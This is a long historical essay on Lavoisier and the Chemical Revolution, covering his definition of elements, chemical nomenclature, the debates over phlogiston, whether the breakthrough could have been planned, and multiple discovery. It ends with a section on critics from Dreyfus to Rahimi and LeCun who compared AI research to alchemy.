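This reasoning depends on Lavoisier's definition of an element. He dismissed arguments about the ultimate ingredients of matter as metaphysical, and thought it very probable that chemists knew nothing about what those ingredients were. He proposed to use "element" for "the last point which analysis is capable of reaching", meaning any substance that chemists had not yet decomposed. Such a substance might turn out to be a compound, but chemists should not suppose so until an experiment proved it.

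Under Lavoisier's definition, a substance counted as an element until someone decomposed it. He wrote that water had undoubtedly been an element to the older chemists, because they could not decompose it, and that it stopped being one when somebody could. Lime was on his list of simple substances in 1789, but it stopped counting as an element after the English chemist Humphry Davy extracted a metal from it in 1808. Lavoisier had not shown that gold was indivisible, but anyone who claimed it was a compound now had to prove it by decomposing it.

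The second change was that Lavoisier routinely used the conservation of mass to calculate quantities he could not weigh and to decide whether an explanation had left something out. The principle itself was much older, since van Helmont had relied on it in his experiments with sand and glass. A commenter on *Alignment's phlogiston*, the LessWrong post that compares alignment research to alchemy, lists the composition of air, oxidation and the conservation of mass as the discoveries that made chemistry a science, but only the first two belong to Lavoisier's generation.

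Lavoisier relied on the conservation of mass when he burned phosphorus in a bell-glass of oxygen. The burning used up about 45 grains of phosphorus and 138¾ cubic inches of the gas, which weighed a little over 69 grains. It left a coating of white flakes that he could not collect and weigh, but he reasoned that nothing with weight could have passed through the glass, so the flakes must weigh about 114 grains. He then repeated the experiment in a large globe that he could weigh before and after. The weights agreed, and he remarked that he could have worked this out in advance. By then he was treating conservation as something he knew and using it to check his apparatus.

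Not everyone accepted the rule for gases. Forming water releases a great deal of heat, and some of Lavoisier's opponents took this to mean that the water need not weigh as much as the two gases. Lavoisier also recognised the heat but treated it as weightless, which kept his accounting of weights simple.

The third change was in language. In 1787 Lavoisier, Guyton, Claude Berthollet and Antoine-François de Fourcroy published a new system of chemical names. The old names came from a substance's appearance, its origin or its supposed inventor, and students had to learn them one at a time. Some were also misleading. Lavoisier complained that substances with names like "butter of antimony" and "flowers of zinc" were rank poisons.

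In the new system a simple substance has a simple name, and a compound's name is made up from its ingredients. "Martial ethiops", a name combining Mars, the alchemists' code for iron, with a reference to the colour black, became black oxide of iron. The substance is iron combined with oxygen, and "black" distinguishes it from the red oxide. "Oil of vitriol", which is not an oil, became sulphuric acid, after its base, sulphur. The ending "-ic" means that it has more oxygen than sulphur*ous* acid.

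Chemists who learned these names also learned Lavoisier's theory. To call a calx an "oxide" was to accept that it contained oxygen. Lavoisier acknowledged this, arguing that nobody can improve the language of a science without improving the science. Critics complained that he was discarding their teachers' vocabulary. He answered that two of those teachers, Torbern Bergman and Macquer, had urged the reform, and that Bergman, shortly before he died, had written to Guyton telling him to spare no improper name. Both men had believed in phlogiston, so their support showed that chemists could reject Lavoisier's theory and still see that the old names were bad.

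### Acids, heat and the likeness of metals

Lavoisier formed the name "oxygen" from Greek words for "acid" and "to beget" because he mistakenly thought oxygen was what made acids acidic. Sulphur, phosphorus and charcoal all form acids when they burn, and where a substance forms two acids, the one with more oxygen is stronger. From such cases he concluded that every acid contained oxygen.

Lavoisier's ally Berthollet almost at once found exceptions to the theory that oxygen makes substances acidic. Water is mostly oxygen but is not an acid. In 1789 Berthollet analysed prussic acid (hydrogen cyanide) and found no oxygen in it. Nobody could find any in muriatic acid (hydrochloric acid) either. Lavoisier supposed that chemists had not yet managed to separate it, but muriatic acid contains no oxygen. Berthollet suggested defining acids by their ability to combine with bases to form salts, and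 advised chemists not to worry that "oxygen" comes from the Greek for "acid-former". In 1790 the German chemist Johann Westrumb showed that many substances burn in chlorine, so Lavoisier's claim that burning always requires oxygen was also too broad.

Lavoisier also treated heat as a weightless fluid, which he called caloric. He thought oxygen gas was a compound of caloric and a solid or liquid base. In his account, burning phosphorus combined with the base and released the caloric as heat. To measure this heat, he and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace burned substances inside a shell of ice. A pound of phosphorus melted a little over 100 pounds of ice, and a pound of charcoal melted about 96.

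Lavoisier's measurements were useful, but his theory resembled the one it replaced. In both theories, burning released an invisible substance, either phlogiston from the fuel (Stahl) or caloric from the air (Lavoisier). Blumenthal and Ladyman quote Lavoisier's remark that chemists were not obliged to think of caloric as a real substance, since the word only meant the cause of heat. But he still listed it next to light in his table of simple substances.

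Lavoisier's chemistry explained some things less well than phlogiston theory had. Phlogiston theory held that all metals contain the same ingredient, which explained why they are all shiny and malleable and look much more alike than their calxes do. Lavoisier treated metals as separate elements, which made their likeness a coincidence. Chemists had no good explanation for it until physicists discovered the electron more than a century later. *Lost in Innovation*, another LessWrong post, lists the properties of metals among the things phlogiston accounted for, and presents the Chemical Revolution as a case of reformers discarding valuable insights along with errors.

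Phlogiston also gave a rough account of why fuels burn and ash does not. Nineteenth-century scientists later described this difference in terms of energy. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that the phlogiston theory described part of the world's causal structure correctly. Cavendish wrote that removing dephlogisticated air (oxygen) from a body was equivalent to adding phlogiston to it. But once chemists could collect and weigh oxygen, they had little use for a second substance that was its exact opposite.

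### How fast chemists changed their minds

Kusch reports the historian Carlton Perrin's count of the French authors who took a public position. By 1789, 45 of them had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's theory. Another 24 declared for it during the 1790s, and 6 continued to resist. So 60 per cent of these 75 authors had changed sides within seventeen years of the sealed notes, and 92 per cent eventually did. The count leaves out anyone who kept quiet, and chemists with doubts may have found it easier to say nothing once the theory was in fashion.

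Kirwan was the most important convert outside France. In 1787 he published a defence of phlogiston in which fixed air was a compound of inflammable air and dephlogisticated air. Marie-Anne Paulze Lavoisier, Lavoisier's wife, translated it into French, and her husband and his allies added a reply to each chapter. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791, mainly because he knew of "no clear and decisive experiment" that produced fixed air from those two airs.

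In Germany the argument took place between 1790 and 1793, and was mainly about whether the red calx of mercury gave off oxygen when heated. Several German chemists claimed that fresh calx did not, and that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water from the air. Chemists in Berlin repeated the experiment many times and always found oxygen. By 1792 their opponents conceded that oxygen appeared but said it came from the water. They proposed first driving all the water out of the calx, then heating it further to see if any oxygen came off. But they also said that if any did, some water had obviously been left in the calx, so no result could have counted against them.

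Sigismund Hermbstädt of Berlin broke the deadlock in 1793. He ran the experiment in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students, and used some calx that the opponents had sent him. Each time, the gas weighed as much as the calx had lost. He published the results in a widely circulated periodical. His opponents objected that some of the witnesses were not experts, but they conceded within a few months.

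Sweden was later still. The first defence of Lavoisier's theory there appeared in 1795, and the first Swedish textbook based on it in 1798.

Priestley never gave up phlogiston, but according to Kusch he gradually accepted more of Lavoisier's chemistry, and from 1796 this included the oxidation of metals. In France, Antoine Baumé, Balthazar-Georges Sage and the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck continued to resist Lavoisier's chemistry. Cavendish stopped defending phlogiston but never endorsed the alternative. Davy considered reviving it in 1807, when Britain was at war with France, and complained of the "imperial despotism of oxygen". He dropped the idea after the war ended.

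### Whether the evidence compelled the change

Many philosophers associate the episode with the idea of a scientific revolution, largely because of Thomas Kuhn's book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), according to Chemistry World's *How an event in chemistry shaped philosophy*. Eddy and colleagues recount that Kuhn took the story from James Bryant Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard, who had told it as a duel between Priestley and Lavoisier.

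Kuhn argued that the two sides in a scientific revolution have different paradigms, or shared models of which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. Lavoisier's supporters thought that a theory of calcination had to account for the weights. Someone who mainly wanted to know why metals resemble one another would have judged the theories differently. In Kuhn's view, no neutral rule could decide between these standards. He thought Priestley was unreasonable to resist for as long as he did, but that a historian could not find a point at which resistance became illogical.

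In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Hasok Chang argues that no standard philosophical theory of scientific method can explain why European chemists would have switched to Lavoisier's chemistry suddenly and almost unanimously. He suggests that when philosophers cannot make sense of an event, historians should consider whether it happened as described. In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), he lists 26 people who refused to switch, could not decide, or later turned against Lavoisier for other reasons.

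Chang thinks both theories were partly successful and, by modern standards, equally wrong. Each did well on the problems its supporters considered important. Lavoisier's side prized simplicity, while phlogiston's supporters wanted a theory that covered everything. Since nobody could show that one set of values was better, Chang argues, chemists should have kept working on both theories. He believes that if they had, scientists might have made faster progress on energy and electricity, and perhaps found the electron sooner.

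Kusch raises several objections that seriously weaken Chang's history. Three of the people on Chang's list had died by 1786, before the dispute reached its height. Chang counts Berthollet as undecided because he disagreed with Lavoisier about acids, yet Berthollet attacked phlogiston in print and was one of Lavoisier's closest allies. The list also leaves out the far larger number who converted, and Chang does not discuss their reasons. More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors connected electricity with phlogiston, but they did not agree on what either was. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the subject, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's theory suited his electrical research better.

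Kusch's main argument is that most chemists chose between Priestley and Lavoisier by deciding whom to trust. He grants Chang, for the sake of argument, that the experiments and theories alone did not settle the question. Each man thought the other had done the mercury experiment badly, and they could not agree on who was competent without first agreeing on the right result, a problem the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenters' regress. Kusch argues that most chemists got out of it by considering each man's record, his standing and who agreed with him, and that by the 1790s these indirect reasons overwhelmingly favoured Lavoisier.

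This explains well why a chemist in a distant town might reasonably have changed his mind without repeating the experiments. It explains less well how Lavoisier's side came to deserve that trust. In the German dispute, which Kusch uses as his example, Hermbstädt chose his witnesses and his periodical with care, but the publicity would not have helped him if no gas had appeared. He used his opponents' own calx, it gave off gas, and the weights came out as Lavoisier had said they would.

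Blumenthal and Ladyman think the scientific arguments were enough. They compare the theories available in 1790 and 1791 on the gases, calcination, water, acids and heat, and conclude that the case for the new chemistry was overwhelming by then. Phlogiston's defenders no longer shared a single theory. Priestley described oxygen in 1786 as a compound of nitric acid and heat, and also as a simple substance, and in 1790 he said it was about nine-tenths water. Scheele thought it contained phlogiston, while Cavendish thought it was water without phlogiston. None of these theories persuaded the other leading defenders. Lavoisier's theory had faults, especially on acids, but other chemists could test it by repeating his experiments.

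They put the turning point in 1785, after the work on water, and say the advantage of Lavoisier's chemistry became increasingly clear from 1787, but they do not claim that everyone should have switched at once. Chemists had different information and preconceptions, and the whole profession never agreed. Their separate paper, *On Apparently "Crucial" Experiments and Theory Choice in Chemistry*, argues that two experiments of the period decided between testable hypotheses, and that people on both sides recognised them as turning points.

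Blumenthal and Ladyman's comparison gathers evidence that few chemists had in 1790, which is one reason Kusch's point about trust matters. Disagreement among the defenders of phlogiston also doesn't show that all of them were wrong. Chang makes this point in reply to an earlier critic who had relied on the inconsistencies in Kirwan's theory, which didn't refute Priestley's or Cavendish's. But Blumenthal and Ladyman examine those two theories as well, and find that each had problems its author had not solved.

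Klein (2014) questions whether there was a revolution. She argues that if a scientific revolution means a change in what scientists think exists, the kinds of causes they accept and their typical methods, Lavoisier shared too much with his opponents for his work to qualify. This fits the continuity that Holmes found in research on salts. Between 1770 and 1800, however, chemists reversed their account of what happens to burning charcoal.

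On that narrower question, Blumenthal and Ladyman have the better argument. A well-informed chemist could reasonably have kept to phlogiston in 1775, when Lavoisier could not explain inflammable air, but would have found it very hard to justify in 1791. This does not undermine Chang's strongest point, which is about which ideas deserve further work. A chemist could accept that burning charcoal takes in oxygen and still ask what it gives up. Lavoisier's answer was caloric, but he wrongly placed this heat in the oxygen gas and paid little attention to what the fuel contributed.

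## Which parts of the Chemical Revolution were planned

On 20 February 1773 Lavoisier, then 29, wrote a plan for a long series of experiments on the gases that substances take in and give off. He added that the subject seemed likely to cause a revolution in physics and chemistry. Sixteen years later he published the textbook of the new chemistry. His plan settled only the subject and the order of the work, and left out nearly everything he went on to discover, so it does not show that a conceptual breakthrough can be scheduled.

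### The memorandum of February 1773

The historian Guerlac (1961) prints Lavoisier's memorandum in *Lavoisier—The Crucial Year*. Lavoisier began by reviewing what others thought the gas from solids was. Hales and his followers took it for ordinary air. Others found it so unlike the air people breathe that they called it fixed air and treated it as a separate substance. Still others thought every material gave off its own fine vapour, so there could be endless kinds. Lavoisier compared this work to separate pieces of a great chain. He proposed to repeat it with new precautions and join the pieces into a theory.

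He thought most of these authors had neglected where the gas in solids came from. He believed that it came from the atmosphere, so he decided to begin with processes that take in air: the growth of plants, the breathing of animals, combustion, calcination in some circumstances, and certain chemical combinations. This was the most useful part of the plan, because a chemist who only collects gas from a solid cannot tell how the gas got there.

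Lavoisier left open whether the gas was air joined to something volatile from the solid or a substance extracted from the air. The second idea turned out to be right for calcination, but in 1773 he could not identify such a substance. He still wrote of air combining with water, fire and earth, the other three elements of ancient philosophy, to form all compounds. He did not mention phlogiston, and his list did not include the analysis of water, which removed the best evidence for phlogiston ten years later.

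When Lavoisier wrote the memorandum, he could not yet say whether metals absorb air or only part of it. He had chosen a promising subject but had not yet defined a new chemistry. Some later writers have read more into the memorandum. A commemorative booklet from the American Chemical Society says that over the next sixteen years he never doubted his prophecy would be fulfilled. Bret (1994), in *Lavoisier à la régie des poudres*, writes that by February 1773 Lavoisier had defined the whole of the revolution he had in mind.

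Lavoisier made his first important discovery before he wrote the plan. He absent-mindedly dated the memorandum 1772, and many historians accepted that date, which would put the plan before his first experiments on burning. Guerlac showed that he must have written it in 1773, after he had found that phosphorus and sulphur absorb air as they burn, and that lead calx releases about a thousand times its own volume of gas as it turns back into metal.

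Lavoisier had made several plans before that discovery, but none of them pointed to it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lavoisier, Antoine-Laurent*, he decided in May 1766 to test a theory that a special acid makes quicklime caustic. In the spring of 1771 he listed the subjects he meant to pursue next, and burning was not among them. The list consisted of saltpetre, indigo, the causes of changes in air pressure, better hydrometers and the lighting of cities.

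In the summer of 1772 Lavoisier and several colleagues prepared to heat diamonds, metals and minerals with a very large burning lens that belonged to the Academy. On 8 August, in notes on other uses for the lens, he wrote that metals seemed to contain air. He wished he could attach Hales's apparatus to measure it, but feared this would be too difficult. A month later he bought an ounce of phosphorus. His notes from that autumn imply that phosphorus and sulphur led him to metals, but Guerlac thinks he may have started with metals, because he wrote about them in August without mentioning phosphorus or sulphur.

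### What Priestley told Lavoisier in October 1774

The lead experiment was partly misleading because chemists heated lead calx with charcoal to turn it into metal. Anyone who collected the gas got mostly fixed air, and might reasonably conclude that metals absorb fixed air from the atmosphere. The red calx of mercury turns into metal when heated without charcoal, so its oxygen comes off unmixed.

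Priestley visited Paris in October 1774. By his own later account, he surprised everyone at Lavoisier's table by telling them he had obtained a gas from this calx in which a candle burned much better than in common air. Scheele had also described how to make the gas in a letter to Lavoisier at the end of September, though it is unclear when Lavoisier read it.

Lavoisier soon experimented with the mercury calx himself. At Easter 1775 he told the Academy that metals absorb air itself, whole and unusually pure. Priestley, who had by then tested the gas further, pointed out that it was much better than common air for breathing and burning. In the 1778 revision, Lavoisier said that metals absorb only the purest part of the air. So he owed the most important correction to his theory largely to a rival who believed in phlogiston and was working on other questions.

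Lavoisier's plan still made a difference. The other guests had heard the same news, and Priestley already had the gas but used it to extend the phlogiston theory. Lavoisier had spent two years asking what metals take from the air, and he had the apparatus to find out. He might well have studied the mercury calx soon even without Priestley. Pierre Bayen, a French army pharmacist, had reported earlier in 1774 that it turns into mercury without charcoal, though he mistook the gas it released for fixed air.

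### How long the change took

Historians usually date the Chemical Revolution by counting back from Lavoisier's textbook, *Elements of Chemistry* (*Traité élémentaire de chimie*), but other start and end dates would also be reasonable.

| Year | Event | Years since the event above | Years until *Elements of Chemistry* | Years until Karlsruhe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1661 | Boyle publishes *The Sceptical Chymist*, an attack on the accepted lists of elements | – | 128 | 199 |
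| 1727 | Hales publishes his method of collecting gases | 66 | 62 | 133 |
| 1756 | Black publishes his experiments on fixed air | 29 | 33 | 104 |
| 1774 | Priestley obtains oxygen from mercury calx | 18 | 15 | 86 |
| 1789 | Lavoisier publishes *Elements of Chemistry* | 15 | 0 | 71 |
| 1808 | John Dalton publishes his theory of chemical atoms | 19 | – | 52 |
| 1860 | Chemists meet at Karlsruhe to discuss atomic weights and formulas | 52 | – | 0 |

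The change took 199 years if counted from Boyle to Karlsruhe, or 33 if counted from Black to the textbook. The textbook came only 16 years after the memorandum of 1773.

Which end date to choose depends on what chemists needed to know before their science counted as mature. By 1789 they had a sound explanation of burning, but they could not write a formula for water. Dalton proposed that the atoms of each element have their own characteristic weight. To calculate these weights, chemists had to know how many atoms of each element a compound contains. Water contains about eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. If a water molecule has one atom of each, as Dalton assumed, an oxygen atom is eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom is sixteen times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. Chemists were still using both values when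 they met at Karlsruhe, and many accepted sixteen only afterward.

Start dates are harder to defend. Boyle is the traditional choice, but if Alan Chalmers is right that Boyle's theory of matter did little for chemistry, there is no strong reason to begin with him. Hales is also a weak starting point, because he wanted to understand plants and had no plan to reform the theory of burning. Even historians who agree that the revolution was Lavoisier's differ over when it began. Eddy and colleagues note that James Bryant Conant dated it from 1775 to 1789 in the title of his case study, while Frederic L. Holmes gave the usual dates as 1772 to 1789. They also mention Archibald and Nan Clow's 1952 book *The Chemical Revolution*, which is about industry.

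The longer intervals, such as the 128 years leading to the chemistry of 1789, do not measure how long anyone worked on the problem. Lavoisier's directed work on burning and calcination took about thirteen years, from the autumn of 1772 to the public demonstration on water in 1785. He could work that quickly because other people had already provided the trough, the purified materials and several of the gases, mostly for their own purposes. Thirteen years is a fair estimate for the final stage but far too short for the whole process.

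No one could have predicted these intervals. In 1756, Black could not have known that 33 years remained, or that his fixed air would matter more to the theory of burning than the laxative he had set out to study.

### Multiple discovery

Scheele obtained oxygen by about 1772 and Priestley in 1774, and neither knew of the other's work. Lavoisier learned of the gas from Priestley, so he does not count as a third discoverer. Still, two independent discoveries in about three years suggest that the discovery of oxygen did not depend on a particular person. If Priestley had never made the gas, chemists would have read about it in Scheele's book in 1777, two years after Priestley's account appeared.

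The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. In his view, discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 such discoveries and inventions in 1922. Merton added that many authors had reached this idea independently, which made it a multiple discovery too.

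Two years earlier he had gone further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* reports. On this view, even when only one person made a discovery, somebody else would have made it later. Cavendish left many of his results unpublished when he died, and other scientists rediscovered them.

Merton's argument works well for the discovery of oxygen gas. By the early 1770s, anyone with a trough or a bladder, a strong source of heat and some mercury calx could have made it, and several people were heating such substances to see what gases they gave off.

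The explanation of burning is harder to describe as planned. Guerlac credits Lavoisier alone with fully appreciating that air takes part in the chemistry of burning, but the central idea was not new. In 1630 a French physician, Jean Rey, had argued that tin and lead gain weight from the air when they are calcined. He could not collect the air or identify the part that mattered, and his book had little influence. Lavoisier evidently thought that others could reach the explanation with a hint. When he left his sealed note with the Academy in November 1772, he explained that it is hard not to let something slip to friends that might put them on the right track.

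The idea that metals absorb air was probably within several people's reach by 1772, but the decision to do without phlogiston may not have been. Guyton, Macquer, Priestley and Scheele each had an important part of the evidence, yet all four kept phlogiston at the time. Without Lavoisier, somebody would probably have given it up eventually, but historians have no second, independent discovery from which to estimate how long that might have taken.

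Merton's argument also relies on hindsight. A historian can say that the knowledge and tools were in place by 1774 because someone made the discovery then. In 1750 nobody could have checked whether they were in place, because nobody knew which tools the discovery would need. Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out the searches that found nothing, such as the search for a way to make gold, which attracted attention for centuries. By Merton's own reasoning, attention is not enough when the other conditions are missing.

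Later researchers have tried to test Merton's view with citation records. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) counts papers as multiple discoveries if each displaces the same earlier work in later citations. It finds that breakthroughs are usually multiple, as Merton thought, but that the discoveries are not independent. This fits the case of oxygen, where news from England reached Lavoisier before he finished his own work. However, the study relies on the disruption index, which has serious faults. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), one missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other, and the index can miss simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites another. Results like these cannot yet settle how far discoveries depend on individuals.

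### What the French state tried to buy

While Lavoisier was revising his theory, the French government was paying for chemical research with definite goals. Its most urgent need was saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder. Collectors scraped it from damp walls and earth in stables, cellars and homes, and France imported the rest. A private company had held the gunpowder monopoly for a century and made large profits while the army and navy ran short of powder. Bret considers the shortage one of the causes of France's defeat in the Seven Years' War.

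On 1 July 1775 the reforming minister Turgot replaced the company with a state administration and made Lavoisier one of its four directors. Shortly before they took over, the directors sent their regional officers 33 questions about saltpetre, and the twenty surviving replies fill about 350 pages. They also sent a former officer to India to find out how saltpetre forms there. In August the Academy announced a prize for research on the formation and production of saltpetre, to be awarded in 1778. The administration then published a collection of earlier writings on the subject so that competitors would not repeat old work.

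The Academy found no entry good enough in 1778 and put the prize off until 1782. Two brothers named Thouvenel won, one a physician and the other an officer of the gunpowder administration. An engineer from the Venetian Republic shared the second prize with two more men from the administration.

The practical results were mixed. In Touraine, Anjou and Poitou, an inspector taught the collectors to treat their saltpetre-bearing earth with potash, and production doubled in four years. In 1781 the administration ranked charcoals made from different woods, and gunpowder makers still used the ranking under Napoleon. Many landowners and villages built artificial saltpetre beds on the administration's instructions, but Bret judges the beds a relative failure in the long run. In 1788 the directors tried a more powerful gunpowder made with potassium chlorate, which Berthollet had recently studied. It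 exploded at the Essonnes works on 27 October, and one of the directors, Le Tors, was among the dead.

The prize did not lead anyone to discover why saltpetre forms in damp earth. Bacteria in the soil produce the nitrates, as Théophile Schloesing and Achille Müntz showed in 1877, 102 years after the Academy announced its prize. A larger prize would hardly have helped in 1775, because nobody had yet connected microbes with chemical changes in soil.

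The government also wanted soda, an alkali used to make glass and soap, which manufacturers got mainly from the ashes of seashore plants. According to Nesta, the Academy offered 2,400 livres in 1775 for a cheap way to make it, though other accounts place the offer in the early 1780s. Nicolas Leblanc, a surgeon, made soda from common salt. He heated the salt with sulphuric acid to get sodium sulphate, roasted this with chalk and charcoal, and washed the soda out of the residue with water. He received a fifteen-year patent but never the prize money, and the revolutionary government confiscated his factory. British manufacturers later took up the process.

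Leblanc could develop his soda process without a new theory of chemistry, because chemists already knew how to make sodium sulphate from salt and he could find the right additions to the furnace by trial. He also knew what would count as success, since a soap-maker could test the soda and work out what it cost. Success was just as clear when a saltpetre works doubled its output.

A prize for an explanation is harder to judge. In 1747 the academy at Bordeaux awarded one to Laurent Béraut, a Jesuit, for his explanation of why some substances gain weight when they are calcined, a question Lavoisier later answered. The judges had no measurements of the air to check the essays against, so they had to choose the most persuasive one. Chemists were still arguing about the question 25 years later.

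The government did help the conceptual work, though unintentionally. It had appointed Lavoisier because it needed gunpowder, and his post came with a residence at the Arsenal in Paris. He set up his laboratory there in 1776 and did much of his later research on gases in it.

### Planning and the three claims

The claim about content is the best supported of the three claims about scheduling. In his 1773 plan, Lavoisier left open what metals absorb, treated water as an element and did not anticipate the new system of chemical names. But he could still choose good problems. He chose to study the absorption of air because other chemists had neglected it, and that choice made the later discoveries much more likely.

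Chemists could also plan their instruments, within limits. Lavoisier could order a larger vessel or a better balance once he knew what he wanted to measure. But the trough and the great lens already existed because Hales, a clergyman, had wanted to study plants and earlier academicians had wanted to melt things. A government that wanted a theory of burning in 1720 would probably not have thought to pay Hales to collect air from peas.

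Whether more effort could have brought the breakthrough sooner depends on the period. In 1700, more money would mostly have paid for chemists to heat and weigh more solids while the gas escaped. After Hales and Black, extra effort was much more likely to help, and some of it would have cost little money. Guerlac found that French readers had no reliable translation of Black's experiments until 1773, seventeen years after Black published them. A French medical journal had printed a badly shortened version in 1758, with a footnote rejecting the results on the authority of Lavoisier's teacher Rouelle. Between February and August 1773, the leading French science journal published many papers on gases, especially Black's and Priestley's. A good translation in 1757 might have saved French chemists some years, though Lavoisier made his first discoveries about burning without knowing much about Black's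 work.

By 1773 some people could tell that a change in chemistry was near, though nobody predicted the date. Baumé, who later resisted Lavoisier's chemistry, reported that year that certain physicists expected fixed air to replace phlogiston and bring about a total revolution in chemistry. They were right to doubt phlogiston but wrong about which gas would replace it. There is no record of how many similar expectations came to nothing. On this evidence, a well-informed chemist of 1773 could reasonably have expected a new theory of burning within a generation. The same expectation in 1700 would have been little better than a guess, and it would have been wrong.

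## Why machine-learning researchers have called their own field alchemy

Critics have compared AI to alchemy since 1965, but they have meant different things by it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was attacking an older kind of AI, whose programs followed rules that people had written, and he meant that researchers could not reach their goal with these methods. The machine-learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht revived the comparison in 2017 to describe deep learning. They meant that their colleagues were using methods that worked without being able to explain why.

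### Hubert Dreyfus and rule-based AI

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. According to Brey (2001), RAND came into contact with Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the field's promises with its results.

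In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus found that the chess program Simon had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote around the year 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but one of its pioneers now called the outlook for high-quality translation grim.

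Dreyfus saw the same pattern throughout the field, with early success on simple cases followed by very little. He thought the programs lacked people's ability to notice what matters without checking everything. In one of Newell and Simon's studies, a chess player said he noticed an undefended rook. Dreyfus argued that the position as a whole had drawn the player's eye to the rook before he started working through possible moves, and that he could not have found it by checking every piece in turn. A program could only work through moves, and the possibilities multiply too fast for it to check them all.

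Dreyfus turned to alchemy at the end of the paper. He wrote that the alchemists had been so successful at distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that centuries of failing to make gold did not discourage them. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had argued that nobody had found an insurmountable hurdle between existing programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their argument as a fifteenth-century case for the philosophers' stone, changing little except the subject. He added that people did eventually get gold from lead, "but only after we abandoned work on the alchemic level".

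"Alchemy" in this sense is a research programme whose early successes hide that its methods cannot reach its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word similarly when writing about the six hopeless plans for making gold. Dreyfus knew from nuclear physics that chemistry could not achieve the alchemists' goal, but the chemists of the Paris Academy could not have known this in 1740. Dreyfus admitted that he could not prove AI impossible either, and asked readers to judge it by its promises and results.

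Brey reports that Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drafted a long rebuttal in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which disputed even the story about the geometry proof.

Terry Winograd, who had written a program that followed English instructions about toy blocks, accepted in *On Some Contested Suppositions of Generative Linguistics about the Scientific Study of Language* (1977) that AI resembled medieval alchemy, since researchers were mixing things together to see what happened. But he replied that the alchemists' practical experience had supplied the data from which others built a theory of chemistry. The history partly supports him. Chemists inherited a good deal from the alchemists' workshops, but little knowledge of gases, which they most needed to explain burning, so even plentiful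 experience may leave out what a theory needs.

Winograd himself later wrote that he had come to see more truth in the criticisms of AI than in the enthusiastic predictions, and he compared the kind of intelligence that AI was then producing to bureaucracy. Both remarks come from the abstract of a paper on thinking machines, which Marciszewski (1998) reprints in *Were Dreyfus and Winograd Right?*

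Dreyfus was right about written rules, but he was wrong to claim that major progress would need machines of an entirely different sort from digital computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, a method Dreyfus had thought inadequate. The win came thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Today's translation programs also run on digital computers, though they learn from examples instead of following a linguist's rules.

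Dreyfus, the philosopher who introduced the comparison with alchemy, had aimed it at rule-based programs. By 1992, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he considered that approach a failure and neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems, much more plausible. He also noted that the designer of a network can only hope it will respond sensibly to inputs that were not in its training.

### The argument at the 2017 conference

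In December 2017 Rahimi and Recht won an award at NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper that had proved its worth. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemy had worked to some extent, and credited it with metallurgy, glass-making and medicines. (Alchemists improved all three, but they had existed long before alchemy.) He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services. But machine learning was starting to affect healthcare and elections, and he wanted such systems to rest on verified knowledge.

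The following week, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi had used "alchemy" to mean a way of working that gives practical results, not as an insult. They wanted researchers to experiment as physicists do, changing one thing at a time to explain a puzzling effect. They were not asking for more mathematics or slower invention. Recht wrote that too many researchers had come to think that experimenting meant beating a benchmark (a standard test used to compare programs) or trying things until something worked.

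*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) took the comparison in the same spirit, as a remark about tricks that work well but are poorly understood. When teaching cryptography, its writer often compares early codes, used before the subject had a mathematical theory, to alchemy.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook and had helped to develop neural networks, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices, such as the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane, had almost always come before the theory that explained them. In his view, theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only after it has become useful. He likened blaming machine learning for its lack of theory to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine,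 for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the theory behind it.

LeCun also thought the criticism could do harm, as he believed similar doubts had done before. Training a neural network is like looking for the lowest point in a landscape with many valleys, and nobody could prove that the search would end in a good one. By his account, this led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees, even though neural networks worked. He compared them to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because it is too dark where the keys fell. His examples of the safer methods included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award.

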